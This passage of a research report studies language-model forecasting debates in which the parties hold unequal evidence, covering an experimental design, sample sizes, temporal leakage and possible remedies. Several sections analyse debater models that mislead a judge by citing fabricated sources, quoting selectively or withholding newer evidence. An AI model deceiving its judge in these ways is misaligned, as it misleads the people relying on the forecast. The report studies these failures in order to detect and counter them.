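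Rumours can also mislead forecasters, as the tariff question shows, and so can true news that looks relevant but barely affects the outcome. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested small models on 500 resolved questions, only 15% of which resolved "yes". With no articles, one version of Qwen 2.5 7B had a Brier score of 0.159. With retrieved news, its score worsened to 0.250, because it tended to give higher probabilities when it had more articles. The model seems to have treated coverage of a topic as evidence that the event would happen. An opponent with no news but a good idea of how rarely such events occur would have made better forecasts.

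Invented sources are even worse. The Brier score of a better-calibrated version of the forecaster worsened from 0.184 with genuine news to 0.372 after Lu and Zhang added fabricated articles. Articles written to be balanced also worsened it, to 0.227, so part of the damage came from the extra text on the topic. In a separate comparison, fabricated articles moved forecasts about as far when attributed to an obscure site as when attributed to a major news agency. These models are small, but a debater could win a concession from one by citing a source that doesn't exist.

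Selective quotation is harder to detect because every word can be true. Suppose a debater with July's pages has to argue that no model will pass 50%. It could quote GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was a record, and leave out Opus 5's 30.16%. Software like Khan and colleagues' would mark the quotation as verified. The judge might then treat 7.8% as July's best score, which could mislead it more than hearing nothing about July.

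### What a judge can learn from silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, explained why withholding evidence should fail. They analysed sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it but can't fake the proof. The seller of the best product will show its proof. Buyers then know that any product without proof is not the best and lower their offers, which gives the next-best seller a reason to show proof too. This repeats until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by showing proof, so buyers should assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

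The same reasoning applies to the party that has to argue "no" on the ARC-AGI-3 question. If July's best score had still been low, the party would have quoted it. A judge who knows the party has July's pages should therefore infer from its silence that the score was high, and move from 5% to 39% as though the party had disclosed the score.

The argument breaks down when the judge doesn't know what the party could have found. A party with only April's pages is also silent about July, and it can't prove that it has nothing newer. Let q be the probability, in the judge's view, that the party has July's pages. The earlier figures give a 7.75% chance of a score of about 30% by July, and a 3% chance (5% × 60%) that there is such a score and the answer is also yes. A party without July's pages is always silent, and one with them is silent only if the score was high, so

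P(yes | silence) = [0.05(1 − q) + 0.03q] / [(1 − q) + 0.0775q].

| Judge's probability that the party has July's pages | Correct forecast after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 35% |
| 100% | 39% |

If the judge thinks it equally likely that the party has or lacks July's pages, the party's silence raises the correct forecast by only two points, whereas disclosing the score would raise it by 34. The party therefore benefits from hiding the score, even against a perfectly rational judge. If the judge is 90% certain that the party has the pages, silence still avoids more than half of the 34-point rise.

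Telling the judge the date of each party's search snapshot would remove most of this uncertainty, but not all, because a July search can miss the page that matters. The judge would also have to draw the inference from the dates, and there seems to be no published test of whether language models do this. The hidden-profile experiments are not encouraging, since groups of models often failed to bring out facts that only one member had.

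### The case for deferring

Deferring to someone better informed is often correct, though much of the research on conformity treats giving way as a fault. GPT-4.5 led other models on ForecastBench's market questions mainly by copying the market price. In the three successful pairings of Elasky and colleagues, the judge's score ended within 0.03 of the critic's, as one would expect if a weaker judge sensibly relied on a better critic.

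Under the Brier score, a party with older data can gain by copying a party with newer data even if that party is a fairly poor forecaster. A forecast's expected loss exceeds the minimum by the square of its distance from the correct probability. If the correct probability is 39% and the older-data party stays at 5%, it is 34 points off. Adopting the newer-data party's forecast therefore improves its expected score as long as that forecast lies between 5% and 73%.

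The limit matters when a weaker model has July's data and a stronger one has April's. Suppose the weaker model forecasts 80%. If the stronger model adopts that forecast, its expected Brier score worsens from 0.35 to 0.41. If it accepts the weaker model's 30.16% figure but estimates the implications itself, it can reach a forecast of 39% and a score of 0.24. The weaker model can then adopt that forecast and improve its own score from 0.41 to 0.24. In this example the weaker model gains more accuracy from the debate (0.17) than the stronger one (0.12), although it supplied the only new fact.

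Both gains depend on the stronger model deferring on what happened in July and the weaker model deferring on what that implies for December. The stronger model can easily accept the July fact if it can open a source for it. The weaker model has no equally simple way to check the 39% estimate, and if it judges by confidence or the length of the argument, it may trust a bad estimate as readily as a good one.

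## Separating the effect of newer evidence from the effect of debate

If a weaker model forecasts better after debating a stronger one that has newer documents, the exchange of arguments may have helped. But the weaker model might have improved just as much if it had read the newer documents itself, or if the stronger model had reasoned well about old ones. A five-arm experiment could separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have run one.

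### Five arms

Every arm uses the same questions and is scored on the weaker model's final forecast. In the table, "April" is an older search snapshot and "July" is a newer one, and a party with the July pages also has the April pages. The log losses are invented to show how to read the results.

| Arm | Weaker model has | Stronger opponent has | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, old evidence | April | no opponent | 0.55 |
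| Alone, newer evidence | July | no opponent | 0.48 |
| Debate, stronger model better informed | April | July | 0.49 |
| Debate, both on old evidence | April | April | 0.54 |
| Debate, weaker model better informed | July | April | 0.46 |

The two arms without debate differ only in their documents, so the 0.07 difference between them measures the effect of newer evidence. Debating an opponent that also has only April's pages improves the weaker model's score by 0.01 over forecasting alone from those pages. If the opponent has July's pages, the score improves by a further 0.05. In this example, the opponent's newer pages therefore give the weaker model about 70% of the improvement it would get from having those pages itself.

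A researcher who ran only the first and third arms would find an improvement of 0.06 and could easily attribute it to debate, although five-sixths of it came from the pages from July.

In the last arm, the opponent has no newer evidence, so the improvement from 0.48 to 0.46 must come from its reasoning or from the exchange itself. The debates already produce a cleaner measure of capability, because each debater makes a forecast before reading its opponent's. When both have April's pages, the gap between their first forecasts measures the difference in capability, provided that neither model's training data includes anything later. The first forecasts from all three debates also show whether a weaker model with July's data forecasts better than a stronger one with April's.

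The debate on old evidence still combines the effect of having an opponent with the effect of that opponent being stronger. A sixth arm, in which the weaker model debates a copy of itself, would separate the two. The models that forecast alone should also get a second turn, since models change many answers when merely asked to reconsider.

The documents should go directly into the prompt, because a model with a search tool may not use it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and gained less from search than most of the other models. Both snapshots should also come from the same search provider. In *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), switching providers changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the models tested.

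### How many questions it takes

For each question, the researcher subtracts the log loss in one arm from the log loss in another. If these differences have a standard deviation of σ, their average over n questions has a standard error of σ/√n. The average is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of that, the true effect δ must be another 0.84 standard errors away, so δ = (1.96 + 0.84)σ/√n, and

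n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

Schneider and Schramm report a standard deviation of 0.237 for mixed groups with divided information and 0.117 for mixed groups with shared information. Detecting a change of 0.02, about the size of the improvements they observed, takes about 1,100 questions when information is divided and 270 when it is shared. With their 202 questions, they had an 80% chance of detecting changes of 0.047 and 0.023, respectively. The standard deviation was about twice as large with divided information, so the variance and the number of questions needed were about four times as large. They advise other researchers to expect about twice the variance, which is too low.

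Those figures describe how a group's median forecast changed over one exchange, so they are only a rough guide to differences between arms. New documents can change a forecast a lot, which would raise σ. But the effect should also be larger, and at a σ of 0.237, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes only about 180 questions.

It is much harder to show that debate passes on less than the full value of the documents. In the invented results, this requires distinguishing a difference of 0.05 from one of 0.07. If the two differences vary equally and independently, the gap between them has twice the variance of either one, and the experiment needs about 2,200 questions. Correcting for multiple tests increases the number further. With four comparisons, the simplest correction raises a requirement of 1,100 questions to about 1,570. Researchers can reduce the noise by generating each first forecast once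 and reusing it in every arm that needs it.

Samples of this size are affordable. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), from the company FutureSearch, puts the cost of a forecast at about $1 with a frontier model that does its own research. FutureSearch compared its own forecasting system with a rival on 1,810 questions and found a lead of 0.010 ± 0.003 on a score similar to the Brier score. It argues that almost any two competent systems would be tied on a few dozen questions.

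### Keeping later knowledge out of the models

Each party gets information from its training and from its documents, so the researcher has to set a cutoff date for each source. Both models' training data should end before the date of the older snapshot, so Claude Opus 5, which has a cutoff of May 2026, couldn't be the party limited to April. Telling it to ignore what it learned later wouldn't help, as the FinDendro results showed for GPT-5. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably judge whether their own knowledge dates from before the limit.

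A developer's stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model's training data contains nothing later, either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a version of GPT-4o whose stated cutoff was October 2023. Asked when President Biden had met President Xi that year, the model answered that it had no record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. Paleka and colleagues don't treat this as proof, since the press had discussed a November visit in October and the model may have guessed the day. They recommend leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the release date, which is a strict upper limit on how recent the model's information can be unless the developer later adds news to the system prompt.

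The safest experiment would use questions that are still open, but then the researcher has to wait for the answers. Pastcasting gives immediate results, but information from after the forecast date may leak in.

Some of that leakage comes from the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. The ARC-AGI-3 question has a similar flaw, but its inclusion reveals a "yes". It runs until 31 December 2026, so a researcher who collects resolved questions in October can include it only because the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test,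 which would exclude the ARC-AGI-3 question until January 2027.

### Keeping later facts out of the documents

Building an April snapshot in October with a date-limited web search can let in later information. Paleka and colleagues show two ways this happens. A page can keep its original date after someone updates it, and the search engine's ranking of old pages can reflect later events. Their search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

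El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date limits fail. They searched for pages on about 390 resolved questions, with the limit set to the day each question opened. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page directly revealed the answer. One such page was a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. On another, the main article didn't reveal the answer, but a list of related stories beside it did.

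They then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 of the questions for which a page revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks. The average benefit across all questions would be smaller, since these 93 were chosen for their leaks.

In the five-arm experiment, leaks could hide the effect of newer evidence. If April's snapshot contains facts from July, the arms with old evidence do better than they should, and July's pages seem to add little. The older snapshot may also contain more leaks. On Google, about 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025, probably because people had more time to update the older pages.

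FutureSearch's answer is RetroSearch, a search engine over saved copies of web pages. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025), in *Bench to the Future*, introduced the pastcasting benchmark that uses it, with tens of thousands of saved pages for each question. According to FutureSearch, a query goes through these steps:

1. RetroSearch sends the query to a live Google search.
2. It looks up each result in its database of saved pages and removes any result it doesn't have.
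3. A small language model writes new snippets from the saved text.
4. The forecasting model receives the results in Google's usual format.

The model therefore reads only saved text, but Google's current ranking still determines the order of the results. Wang and colleagues point out that a page can rise to the top because of later events, and that the same query can return different results on different days. They rank results from their own archive of about 20 million news pages using only text captured before the forecast date. They also use live web pages, but first a reviewing model that sees neither the question nor the answer removes any that might contain later information. It removed 16% of the pages, including some that were probably harmless. The archive alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement from using both sources.

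A frozen archive can't remove what a model learned in training. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues built a second benchmark of 1,417 questions that FutureSearch had asked in October 2025 and resolved in December (*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 has a training cutoff of January 2026, so its training data covers the whole period. Liptay and colleagues confirmed that the model showed leakage and ruled it out for the benchmark.

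For the third edition, with questions from late April and May 2026, FutureSearch checked Claude Opus 5 in several ways and found no leaked outcomes. The model got none of five hard-to-guess events from May right, and its advantage over other models wasn't concentrated on the questions closest to its cutoff. But FutureSearch couldn't rule out that a model trained on more recent news makes better searches. If the stronger debater also has the later cutoff, the benefit of those searches would look like greater capability.

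Even a low leak rate adds up over many search results. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of its filtered search results still contained later facts, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports about 1.5%. If leaks at the lower rate were spread at random, a model that saw 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9863⁵⁰). Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so fewer questions would be affected. Most leaks also don't reveal the answer.

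The most reliable method is to save search results while the questions are still open. Tao and colleagues did this every two days for 150 questions. When they repeated the searches with date limits after the answers were known, the results almost directly revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. Their saved results would make excellent older and newer snapshots, but 150 questions are too few to detect a change of 0.02.

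*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of 1,568 resolved Polymarket questions. It replays each question at three or more dates, and at each date a model can search only news published up to that day. Ye, Wang and colleagues tested 12 models on the 230 most recent questions. The average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of a question's life to 0.606 in the last third, but stayed flat for models without search. Most of the questions have more than two possible answers, so these scores aren't comparable with others in this report. This test is close to the comparison between the two lone arms, and it supports the idea that newer evidence helps a single model.

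A debate experiment could use all 1,568 questions if both models' training data ended before June 2025. GPT-4o and GPT-5 meet this condition, according to their stated cutoffs. That would be enough questions for the 1,100-question comparison, but the models would no longer be current. The articles' dates are another limitation, because they come mostly from the pages' own metadata, which can be wrong.

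### Telling each party how old the evidence is

The same design can test a remedy for unequal information by adding it to the debate in which the stronger model is better informed. The simplest remedy is to state today's date and the date of the newest page each party has. In the ARC-AGI-3 debate, both prompts would give today's date as 31 July and the date of the newest page as 30 April for one party and late July for the other. This should stop the party with older pages from treating April's record as current. It would also help a judge see what a silent party could have known.

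This remedy adds only one sentence to the prompt, but the party with older data may then defer on everything, including what July's score implies for December. For debates, it is only a proposal. Schneider and Schramm included the current date in the prompts for every condition, so its effect is unknown. Outside debate, Ahmed and colleagues found that large models responded well to a statement that guidance had expired, but hardly at all to ordinary dates.

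Stating the dates of conflicting sources may also not be enough to make a model favor the newer one. Wang and colleagues examined cases in which search had made forecasts worse, and found that several models had trusted a specific but unofficial report, such as a launch window shared on social media, over a newer official statement. These are only a few examples, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

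### Exchanging documents before arguments

Both parties could instead share their documents before the debate starts. This removes the information asymmetry. It also makes double counting less likely, because both parties can see when their forecasts rely on the same article.

Sharing all the evidence at the start worked very well in tests on hidden-profile puzzles, but the results for forecasting are less encouraging. InfoDelphi did slightly worse when every agent had all the evidence, although that difference could be chance. Two plausible drawbacks are a longer prompt and more similar errors among the agents. Asking agents for their first forecasts before they share evidence would preserve some independence.

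A model can also forecast worse with another party's research than with its own. In the experiments of Liptay and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.131 when it did its own research and 0.153 when it was given summaries and couldn't search. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well either way (0.143 and 0.141). The summaries replaced the models' own research, whereas debaters would keep theirs and add the opponent's, so the loss should be smaller in a debate. Giving the opponent the original pages would also keep details that a summary leaves out.

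### Checking cited sources

A checker can confirm that each source a debater cites exists, has the right date and supports the claim. This catches invented sources and misread tables, but not selective quotation.

Parts of this have been tested, though apparently not in a forecasting debate between unequally informed models. Khan and colleagues used software to verify quotations in debates about stories. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* describes a system that splits a forecast's rationale into separate claims, checks the date of each and has the model rewrite the forecast using only the claims that pass. On 2,769 forecasts, the system reduced leakage without losing accuracy only when it used both search and checking. It is designed to keep later information out, but the same procedure could flag debate claims that rely on an outdated page.

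Checking requires extra model calls, and a strict checker also rejects some true reports, as Zhang and Stadie's safeguards did. In a debate, it would probably reject the newest reports most often, because few other pages confirm them yet. Marking unconfirmed claims may be better than deleting them.

### Weighting forecasts by age

The last remedy applies after the debate, when someone combines the two forecasts. InfoDelphi's confidence weighting gave the older-data party most of the weight and produced 7%. Weighting by age would do the reverse. One option is to use the survival formula, which gave April's record a 16% chance of still standing at the end of July. If the older-data party gets a weight of 0.16 and the newer-data party a weight of 1, the pooled log odds are

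(0.16 × −2.94 + 1 × −0.45) / 1.16 = −0.79,

which is a probability of 31%. That is much closer to the correct 39% than either 7% or the simple average of 22%.

The method ignores capability. If the newer-data party is a weaker model that overreacts and forecasts 80%, the same weights give 69%, and the better reasoner has hardly any influence. The weights also depend on which fact the researcher chooses, since a benchmark record goes out of date much faster than a base rate. If the older-data party accepted July's score during the debate, its final forecast is no longer based on old evidence, so there's no reason to discount it.

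Weighting debaters by the age of their evidence seems to be only a proposal. Ye and colleagues' results support giving newer evidence more weight when the model is the same, but they don't show how much weight a weaker model's newer forecast deserves. Researchers could estimate that without running a debate by pairing a stronger model's earlier forecast with a weaker model's later forecast on the same question. They could then find the weights that minimise log loss on half the questions and test them on the other half.
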